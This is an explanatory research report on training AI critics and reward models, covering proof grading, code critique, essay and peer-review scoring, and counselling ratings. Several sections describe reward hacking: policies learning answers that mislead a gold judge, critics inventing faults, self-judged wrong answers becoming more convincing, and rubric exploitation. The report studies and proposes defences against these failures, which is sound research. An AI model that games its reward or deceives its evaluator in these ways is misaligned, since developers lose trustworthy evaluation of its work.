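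Li and colleagues tested critics based on two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. These are the average scores across seven tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| The Qwen team's combined reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The Qwen team's reward did no better than verdict-only training here. But it needs a human critique for every pair, so the critic trained with it had only 12,000 comparisons, while the verdict-only critic had 60,000. The result doesn't contradict the Qwen team's own comparison, but it shows that a larger set of simpler labels can make up for a less informative reward.

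Li and colleagues also used two measures of overlap with human reasons on HelpSteer3, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. For the first, they took the pairs that every method judged correctly, split each rationale into separate claims, and calculated an F1 score, which penalises both missing human reasons and adding claims that match none of them. The second is the share of a critic's correct verdicts whose main arguments overlap with the human ones by half or less.

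Removing the reward for rationales, while keeping the guided second attempts, worsened both measures. For the Gemma critic, F1 fell from 19.4% to 15.0%, and the share of right verdicts with poor overlap rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. Its average across the seven tests fell by 2.2 points. The Qwen critic changed in the same way, losing 2.3 points. So the rationale reward seems to account for much, but not all, of EnGRICH's advantage.

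An F1 of 19.4% is still low. Most of the critic's claims don't match a human reason, though they could be sound points that people didn't mention.

### When the human reasons are incomplete

Rewarding a critic for matching human reasons has the same weakness as rewarding it for matching human verdicts. If people consistently overlook something, the critic can learn to leave it out.

Suppose an annotator fails our odd-numbers proof because it never says that k is a whole number, but doesn't notice that both numbers use the same k. A critic that fails the proof for the repeated k has found the more serious fault, but that fault isn't on the annotator's list. The Qwen team's reward gives the critic a 0, the same as if it had passed the proof.

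EnGRICH is less strict, but it instructs its checking model to mark a key point as missing when the critic gives "a different reason". If the key points followed this annotator's complaint, the critic would get a reward of 1 for noticing the repeated k and 1.5 for making the same complaint as the annotator. If three of four judgments make that complaint and one notices the repeated k, the mean reward is 1.375, so the better judgment gets an advantage of −0.375 and training makes it less likely.

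Wang and colleagues' results suggest that critics learn some habits of particular annotators. Compared with no training, training with the study's combined reward raised rationale consistency by 0.121 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 0.014 on creative writing. However, the same training improved verdicts on mathematics and code, where imitating an annotator's habits wouldn't help much, so the critics must also have learned something useful from the human reasons.

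Li and colleagues also have some evidence that the critiques from EnGRICH's critic are useful. They had other models revise answers to mathematics, coding and general questions using critiques from each critic, and EnGRICH's consistently led to larger improvements than the others. But each critic also chose which two answers the other model would revise, so better choices may explain part of the gain.

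A model usually decides whether two reasons match, so a critic could also learn to write whatever that model accepts. Wang and colleagues argue that matching reasons is much easier than judging answers. When they replaced a Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1 as the grader, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). They also used different graders for training and for the final measurement, so the improvement wasn't specific to the training grader. But two models can make the same mistakes, and agreement between them doesn't show that people would match the reasons the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee alignment with people on new kinds of data or eliminate reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend).

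EnGRICH's ablations also show how hard it is to predict what people would say about pairs they haven't discussed. When the model that writes key points learned only from the human critiques and then stayed fixed, the critics averaged 66.2 and 66.7 on the seven tests, about the same as with verdict-only training. The full method kept training that model, partly by rewarding key points that favoured rationales with correct verdicts, so its success depends on verdict labels as well as human reasons.

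### Checking whether a fault is real

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-grading project from the start of this report, took a different approach. Its first reward for the critic was:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |\hat{s} - s|)$$

The critic's score is ŝ, the expert's score is s, and the format term is 1 or 0. If an expert gave a proof 0, the critic could earn the full reward by giving it 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues saw this as a serious weakness, because the reward didn't depend on whether the faults the critic listed were real.

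They therefore had mathematicians read the critic's analyses and score each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The mathematicians considered whether the faults were real and whether they justified the critic's score. A second model learned by RL to predict these ratings, and its rating multiplied the critic's reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |\hat{s} - s|) \times r_{\text{check}}$$

If a critic now gives our proof a 0 for an imaginary algebra mistake, and the second model rates the analysis 0, the critic gets no reward. It also gets no reward if it misses the repeated k and passes the proof, because its score is wrong. The reward therefore discourages both invented and missed faults.

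The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The model that measured this improvement also supplied the training reward, so mathematicians might have found a smaller one. But the result shows that a critic's reasons can improve without its verdicts becoming more or less accurate, and a test of verdicts alone would not detect that improvement.

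The quality of the critic's analyses still matters because DeepSeek's proof-writing model uses them to revise its proofs. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek paired each promising proof with eight of the critic's analyses, prioritizing those that reported faults. An invented fault could lead the model to rewrite a step that was already correct.

This check avoids much of the problem with matching human reasons. If an annotator overlooked the repeated k, the critic can still earn full credit for reporting it, as long as the second model recognises that the fault is real. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, which seems right for mathematics. Anyone can confirm that the repeated k is a fault by noticing that the argument doesn't cover 3 + 5. The check is harder to apply to a complaint that a story is dull, because whether that is a real fault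 depends on what readers think.

Even a true rationale might not be the reason for the critic's verdict. A critic could fail the proof because of the proof's informal style and then find the repeated k while writing its explanation. If the critic also fails a version repaired by writing the second number as 2m + 1, the repeated k probably wasn't the reason.

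## Does a critic that agrees better with the gold standard train better models?

Large differences in agreement seem to matter, but small ones don't reliably predict which critic will train the better policy. Developers measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy's answers keep changing during training. The policy learns to produce more of whatever the critic rewards, including answers the critic overrates.

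### Why a test score may not carry over

Suppose critic 1 gives full marks to every answer with an invented citation and judges all other answers correctly. Only 1% of the test answers have an invented citation, and all of those are bad, so critic 1 agrees with the gold labels 99% of the time. Critic 2 gets a random 10% of answers wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time.

If critic 1 supplies the rewards, an answer with an invented citation never scores below the others in its group and often scores above them. GRPO makes such answers more likely, and eventually the policy may invent a citation every time. Critic 2 would train the better policy. Its mistakes slow training, but nothing about an answer predicts them, so the policy can't learn to cause them.

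*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as growth in the bias term of an equation that matches our T + B + E model. Noise does less harm because it mostly averages out over many updates, so making a critic more stable gives little protection against reward hacking.

This is also called over-optimisation. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a policy against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score a gold reward model gives the policy.

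### Telling apart answers to the same prompt

GRPO compares answers to one prompt with each other, so anything the critic adds to all of them cancels out. We can split the critic's score for answer i to prompt x into the average for that prompt and the answer's difference from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Training uses only the differences between a critic's scores for answers to the same question, but overall agreement also depends on differences between questions. Suppose two answers to an easy question have gold scores of 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question have 2 and 3. A critic that gives them 9 and 8, then 3 and 2, has a correlation of 0.95 with the gold scores. Yet it scores the worse answer higher on both questions, so it would train the policy to give worse answers.

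In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers.

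The critic picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its picks achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would give.

It is easy to raise overall agreement without improving these choices. When Landesberg included some deliberately bad answers, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the critic was no better at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling critics' scores to fit the reference scores, without changing their order, raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the share of the possible improvement that the critics captured.

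Still, overall agreement was a good guide to which critic to use. Landesberg also compared five critics on 500 prompts, and ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by how much improvement they captured. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest correlation, 0.31, and captured 18.6% of the improvement, while GPT-5.2 had the highest, 0.87, and captured 69.4%. Overall correlation is therefore less reliable for predicting how well a critic will choose than for predicting which critic will choose best. Landesberg trained no policies, so the study doesn't show what happens once answers start to change.

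The size of the differences matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models that rank answers correctly but give nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. They proved a lower limit on the time t that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

$$t = \Omega\left(\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}\right)$$

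Here Var(r) is the variance of the rewards for the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower limit is ten times higher. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with a much less accurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

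GRPO's division by the standard deviation should reduce this problem, but it doesn't help when every score in a group is the same. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. If the other 27 were spread at random, about 69% of groups of eight would have had eight perfect scores, and the judge's score would have provided no training signal on those prompts.

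### Finer ratings and better policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the effect of finer scores by training policies on medical and scientific questions. A critic checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since coin flips would do at least as well about 23% of the time, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. But the results differed between the two critics:

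| Critic | Ratings gave the better policy | Effect of ratings on the critic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 comparisons | Higher in 3 of 4 settings |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 comparisons | Lower in 4 of 4 settings |

Ratings lowered the accuracy of the one critic that trained better policies with them. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The mismatch between accuracy and policy quality is more surprising because one of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the finished policies.

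Ratings also made the critics more stable in seven of eight settings, both when Zhang and colleagues repeated the same call and when they told the critic to be stricter or more lenient. But the better policies seem more likely to have come from a drop in tied rewards, which ratings reduced in all eight settings, than from stability. Another of their experiments supports this view. Critics that gave only a verdict, with no written critique, were the most repeatable, but they produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 settings, compared with 12 for critics that gave a verdict and then a critique.

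The same study found that critics were useful for choosing among finished answers. The critic's pick from four answers scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer, and its pick from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The final grader also used a rubric, so these gains are in meeting the listed criteria and may not reflect qualities the rubric left out.

### Similar agreement, very different policies

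*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives the clearest evidence that agreement on a test set can fail to predict the result of training. The researchers had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, act as the gold judge and score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as critics to match those scores. Some critics gave only a score, while others reasoned first. They then used the critics to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results.

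Before training, reasoning critics mostly agreed with the gold judge better than score-only critics did. Training nearly closed the gap, but the policies turned out very differently:

| Critic | Parameters | Alpha with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 14 billion | 0.878 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 14 billion | 0.897 | Similar decline |
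| Reasoning, trained by RL alone | 8 billion | 0.860 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, copied from medium-length examples | 8 billion | 0.860 | Intermediate |
| Reasoning, copied from long examples, then RL | 4 billion | 0.859 | High |
| Reasoning, copied from long examples, then RL | 8 billion | 0.893 | High |

The 14-billion-parameter critic agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic did, but trained much worse policies. Three critics with almost the same alpha, about 0.86, each led to a different outcome. All the critics ended up giving their own policies nearly perfect scores, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen no difference between them. Larger score-only critics delayed the decline in policy quality and allowed a higher peak. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the decline.

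The successful critics had learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, so they may have agreed with it on unusual answers that the test set didn't contain, while the other critics matched it mainly on ordinary answers.

Even the policies that scored best with the gold judge did so with answers that misled it. The critics that seemed to work had probably copied the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths. So in this experiment, neither a critic's agreement with the gold judge nor a policy's high score from it was good evidence that the policy's answers had improved.

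### When agreement differs by a lot

The critics in that study all agreed fairly well with the gold judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared critics that differed more in their agreement with the gold standard. On individual rubric criteria, GPT-4o-mini matched the majority verdict of three frontier models 83% of the time on medical questions and 76% on scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B matched it 92% of the time on both. The researchers used each critic to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with identical settings.

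Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the policy's critic had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weaker critic, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger critic, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weaker critic wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both critics made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

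The policy trained with the critic that agreed better with the gold standard also did better on HealthBench, a separate medical test. It scored 0.316 and was still improving when training ended, while the policy trained with the weaker critic peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that developers can measure without a stronger judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the frontier models' ratings during training, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

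But good agreement on each criterion doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. Even with the stronger critic, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit this kind of exploitation by randomly removing some criteria from the reward at each step. This raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between its scores and those of the judge used in training.

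### More convincing wrong answers

A critic's accuracy can also collapse during training even if the critic doesn't change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. The setup prevented the model from reasoning at length before answering, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair contained one answer the model had accepted and one it had rejected.

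On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge passed 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones before training, and about 97% and 91% afterwards. By these figures, about 48% of its verdicts were correct before training and 27% after. A frozen copy of the original judge was also much more likely to pass the new wrong answers, so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate.

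The danger is greatest when the policy is usually wrong, because it has more wrong answers to make convincing. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gap between it and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap could be as large as 0.80, and it reached 0.74. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 0.09.

Adding other critics didn't solve the problem, because they made some of the same errors. After training, a panel of three judges from different developers, which passed an answer only if all three did, passed 65% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

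Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. If its mistakes are independent of the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers, which is its own error rate on these problems. Zhou also tried a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

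The remedy prevented false progress but didn't raise the policy's accuracy. It also requires a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, it narrowed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the mathematics experiment, the judge, which could reason, solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which couldn't, solved about 20%. Developers will rarely have a judge that much stronger than the policy when they train their strongest models.

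Software must also be able to match the final answer exactly. Our odd-numbers proof has no such answer, because two valid proofs can look completely different. A judge could write a valid proof of its own and still overlook the repeated k in ours.

### Rewarding critiques for the improvement they cause

Another approach is to reward the critic for the results of following its advice, rather than for its verdict. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer programs, with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a programming problem and an attempted solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model uses the critique to revise the solution. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

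Before RL, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques that it had written with access to test results. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, after one revision:

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken | Quality of verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.2% |
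| Fine-tuned | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then RL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.1% |

The middle columns show shares of all problems. Fine-tuning made the critic's verdicts much better but did not increase the number of problems solved. RL increased that number a lot while barely changing the verdicts, so a developer choosing between the last two critics by their verdicts would have seen almost no difference.

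After five rounds of critique and revision, the share of problems solved reached 16.24%. Five rounds with the critic also raised the share for GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 25.45%. Gains on two other programming tests were smaller, and on one of them an untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

This reward avoids several problems with gold labels. It needs no human verdicts or critiques, and it doesn't penalize a critic for noticing a fault that people would overlook. It also discourages inventing faults, because false advice rarely fixes a program. The tests must be thorough, though, or the critic may learn to give advice that helps programs pass without making them correct. The reward also depends on the model that revises the program, because a correct critique gets no reward if that model can't act on it.

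Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested critics on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques led to little extra improvement from the same writer model. Larger writer models improved more than smaller ones when given identical critiques. The researchers therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for one particular writer model.

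No test can show whether an essay has improved, so a model, gpt-oss-120b, judges it from the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It gives the critic a reward from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the essay improved. These criteria keep the critic from getting credit for improvements the writer would have made anyway.

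Kim and colleagues then used DPO to train the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. The writer's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, rose from 72.33 to 75.96, or to 76.72 when they alternated between training the critic and the writer. Much of this gain didn't require a trained critic, since critiques from gpt-oss-120b without critic training raised the score to 75.41.

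The content of the critiques mattered. Before the writer was itself trained, revising its drafts with the trained critic's advice raised the score by 2.78 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with critiques written for other drafts raised it by only 0.55.

However, this method again needs a trusted judge, because the critic learns to produce revisions that gpt-oss-120b will rate as improvements. Policies learned to mislead the same model in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their critic didn't do this. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of 200 prompts. In a blind comparison on 50 writing tasks, at least two of three students preferred the trained writer on 42 tasks and the original writer on three.

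But their training was fairly short, with about 6,000 prompts for the critic and 6,000 pairs of drafts for the writer. In the earlier study, the misleading policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply. A check early in training could miss the problem, so developers would have to keep comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings as training continues.

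## In which domains do these critics succeed or fail?

How much a developer can learn by comparing a critic with human raters depends on the domain. Three conditions seem to explain much of the difference:

- **Whether anyone can check the answer without relying on a rater's opinion.** If a program fails its tests, or a proof doesn't cover 3 + 5, the reward can depend on that fact.
- **How far qualified people agree.** If they often disagree, no critic can match all of them, and a high score may only mean that it has learned one group's habits.
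- **Whether those being rated can adapt to the critic.** A bias towards long essays does limited harm while nobody knows about it. But students who find out will write longer essays, and a policy trained on the ratings will discover the bias without being told.

The kind of critic also varies by domain. Most of the evidence below on essays and peer review comes from RL-trained critics. The studies of counselling and empathy prompted general models without training them, and the main study of creative writing trained its critics by supervised fine-tuning.

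### Questions with known answers

RL has most clearly succeeded in training critics for work that can be checked, such as proofs (DeepSeekMath-V2) and computer programs (CTRL). *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used RL to teach models to handle criticism of their answers to scientific questions. Each model judges only its own work. It answers a question, receives a comment, and then keeps or changes its answer. The comment may be a challenge, a request to check the answer, or praise, but it never contains information about the right answer, so the model has to find any errors itself.

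Criticism can lower the accuracy of even strong models. Qwen3-Max, which is much larger than the models Xu and colleagues trained, scored 51.2% on a set of biology questions before it received comments like these and 48.8% afterward.

A reward for the final answer can't distinguish a model that corrected a mistake from one that was right all along. ReCrit's reward also depends on the first answer:

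| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

These rewards encourage caution about switching answers. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p and the best alternative is right with probability q. Keeping the first answer earns an average reward of 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p), while switching earns q − p − 0.1(1 − p − q). Switching therefore gives a higher average reward only if q is more than about 1.45 times p. If the reward depended only on the final answer, switching would be better whenever q was larger than p.

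As a side effect, the reward is also higher when a model gets the question wrong and then corrects itself than when it is right both times. Xu and colleagues limit this effect by training mainly on the second answer. First-answer accuracy changed little, falling 1.3 points for the smaller model and rising 1.3 for the larger.

On three tests covering chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. For the larger model, Xu and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time:

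| Version (9 billion parameters) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| RL on the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| RL with ReCrit's reward | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| The same, plus a finalizing model | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

The two middle columns are shares of all questions. Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, but the extra changes introduced as many errors as they fixed. ReCrit's reward nearly tripled the corrections and made the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

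The last row adds a separate fine-tuned model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final answer. It raised accuracy by another 2.6 points, but the full system switches away from right answers more often than the untrained model did. Leaving out the finalizing model is better for someone who mainly wants the system to keep its right answers.

Adaptation is less of a danger when the right answer is known, because a policy that learns to give that answer has learned what the developer wanted. This holds only if the reward uses the known answer. In Zhou's experiment, the judge that supplied the rewards was not given the known answer, and the policy learned to write more convincing wrong answers.

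### Essay scoring

Schools and testing companies train essay raters to apply a shared rubric, which gives a critic a fairly steady target even though essays have no objectively correct score. On the ASAP student essays, the RL-trained critic from Jin and colleagues agreed with the human scores almost as closely as a single human rater did.

Prompted critics do worse. Qwen3.7-Max agreed much less with the human scores on the same essays, and the prompted models in Sunkavalli's study agreed only moderately with human scores.

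High agreement on ASAP may not carry over to a new question. ASAP's essays answer only eight questions, which use different score ranges, and in the usual test a critic has already trained on many essays about each one. The critic partly learns what a 4 looks like on each question, but a teacher who sets a new question has no scored essays to train it on. Agreement on the new question would probably be somewhere between that of the trained and the prompted critics, depending on how similar the question and its rubric are to the old ones.

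Agreement with human labels is also a poor measure of how critics handle unusual essays, such as satires, because there are so few of them. The stress tests by Dev and colleagues were too small to settle the question.

The best-known evidence on writing designed to score well comes from older essay-scoring software. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that generates grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords. Commercial scoring software gave these essays high marks. That software relied heavily on features such as vocabulary and sentence length, which correlate with good writing when students aren't trying to fool the scorer.

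A modern critic would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense and reject them. It could still overrate a confident tone or a familiar five-paragraph structure, and students can practise against the same model until they learn which features raise their scores. A kappa calculated on essays from students who had never seen the critic can't show how well its ratings would agree with human ratings after such practice.

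### Peer review

Scientific reviewers agree much less than trained essay raters. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the sample in 2021. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of them, so the observed 23% disagreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35.

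Zeng and colleagues dealt with this disagreement by training their critic, ReviewRL, to predict the average of the reviewers' scores. They tested it on 472 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference:

| Critic | Training | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Prompted | 9.42 | 0.33 |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | Prompted | 5.44 | 0.43 |
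| ReviewRL before RL, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| ReviewRL, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned, then RL | 2.59 | 0.63 |

The two stages of training seem to have fixed different problems. General models tend to overrate papers. Fine-tuning brought the scores down to the reviewers' level, but the fine-tuned model ranked the papers no better than the prompted models did. RL then greatly improved the ranking but reduced the error only slightly. With a mean squared error of 2.59, the critic still typically missed the average score by about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale.

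The test also makes the ranking look better than it would in practice. Zeng and colleagues chose papers whose average scores were spread evenly across the scale, while most real submissions score between 5 and 6. Separating a 3 from an 8 is easier than separating a 5 from a 6, and conferences mainly need help with the close cases. Zeng and colleagues do not report how well one reviewer predicts the average of the others, so it is hard to say how close 0.63 is to human performance.

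Rewarding only the rating did not improve the written reviews. A grading model scored their analytical depth at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.99 before RL. The score rose to 4.18 when half of the reward came from another model's comparison of the critic's review with a reference review. Jin and colleagues had a similar problem with essay feedback, though their feedback got clearly worse.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left ratings out of their critic's training altogether. The scores on record usually date from after the authors have replied, when a reviewer may have changed their mind, so they don't necessarily fit the original review. InternReviewer, a critic with 30 billion parameters, searches a database of papers before it writes. It learned by RL from a reward with four parts:

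$$r = r_{\text{similarity}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{search}} + r_{\text{citation}}$$

A reward model measures how similar the review is to a human one. The rest of the reward follows fixed rules. The critic earns credit for including the required sections within a length limit, for making one or two rounds of searches, and for numbering its references properly. It loses a point if any reference doesn't match a paper found in its searches.

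Su and colleagues call this an objective reward, and it does depend less on a judge's opinion. The citation rules also worked, with the score for references found in the searches rising from −0.82 to 0.86. If a review scores +1 when it has no unmatched references and −1 otherwise, the share of reviews with none rose from about 9% to 93%. However, the rule treats real papers missing from the search results like invented ones, so some of the untrained model's unmatched references may have been real. The rule also doesn't check whether a cited paper supports the criticism.

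The improvement in overall quality is less clear. People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred those of the same model before training in 80% and GPT-5.2's in 90%. These results don't support the paper's claim that its review model surpasses GPT-5, though its companion model for replying to reviews did beat GPT-5.2. Every win rate is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model, in which case InternReviewer won only one more comparison than it did before training.

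Authors can run a critic like this on their drafts and revise in response. If it finds real gaps, they will fix them and the papers will improve. But if it gives higher scores for bold claims or fashionable citations, authors will add those, and checking the critic's agreement with past reviewers would not have revealed the problem.

### Counselling and empathy

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four prompted models with 15 counselling experts. Everyone rated the same 18 sessions, held in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client, although no expert panel for a single session included all 15. One scale measured how well the counsellor drew out the client's own reasons for change. This skill is central to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to strengthen a client's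 own motivation. The reliability figures for that scale are easy to misread:

| Rating | Reliability | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.20 | Agreement between different people |
| Average of 15 experts | 0.79 | The same, after averaging |
| One run of GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | Agreement between runs of the same model |

The reliability figures for GPT-5.5 and a panel of 15 experts measure different things, so GPT-5.5's better figure doesn't necessarily mean it is more reliable. Error in the experts' figure includes every difference of opinion between people, while error in GPT-5.5's includes only differences between its own three runs. An expert who scored the same session three times might also be very consistent, and GPT-5.5 would look less reliable if its disagreements with other models counted as error.

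The reliability of 0.79 is also somewhat too high for the scores the models had to match. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.79 for 15 raters with a reliability of 0.20 each, but only eight to ten experts rated each session. For nine raters, the formula gives 0.69.

A critic's reliability across runs is a poor guide to its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8's reliability on this scale was 0.86, almost the same as GPT-5.5's. But Claude's scores averaged only 0.08 points below the experts' on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.5's averaged about three quarters of a point above.

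All four models rated overall quality too high, by 1.17 to 1.93 points. Some also ranked the counsellors in the wrong order. The experts gave an average of 2.39 to a counsellor with minimal instructions and 3.22 to the same model with a structured method. GPT-5.5 gave them 4.61 and 4.14, and Anthropic's Fable 5 gave them 4.44 and 3.97. Subtracting a constant from these scores would correct the overrating, but the worse counsellor would still rank higher.

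The models' explanations suggest a reason. The models often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained about early advice and shallow responses to the client's feelings. A chatbot trained on the models' ratings would probably learn to be polite and move quickly to a plan.

The experts barely agreed when rating one skill, responding well when a client argues against changing. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.03, partly because the simulated clients hardly ever resisted, which left little to rate. The models still scored this skill high, about 0.9 to 1.5 points above the experts' ratings.

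Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found better results by looking at more specific behaviour. Three experts and a prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 attributes, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The results for individual attributes varied widely:

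| Attribute | Between experts | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's rating and so makes Gemini look somewhat better. Gemini did well at rating behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking questions. It did worst at rating the dismissal of emotions, which is one of the things a developer would most want to detect.

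The study also found that Gemini tended to agree with the experts more on attributes where the experts agreed with each other, and so gave it a clear standard to match. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.67 across the 21 attributes. Crowd workers did not follow this pattern (the correlation was 0.17), and their median kappa with the experts was only 0.33.

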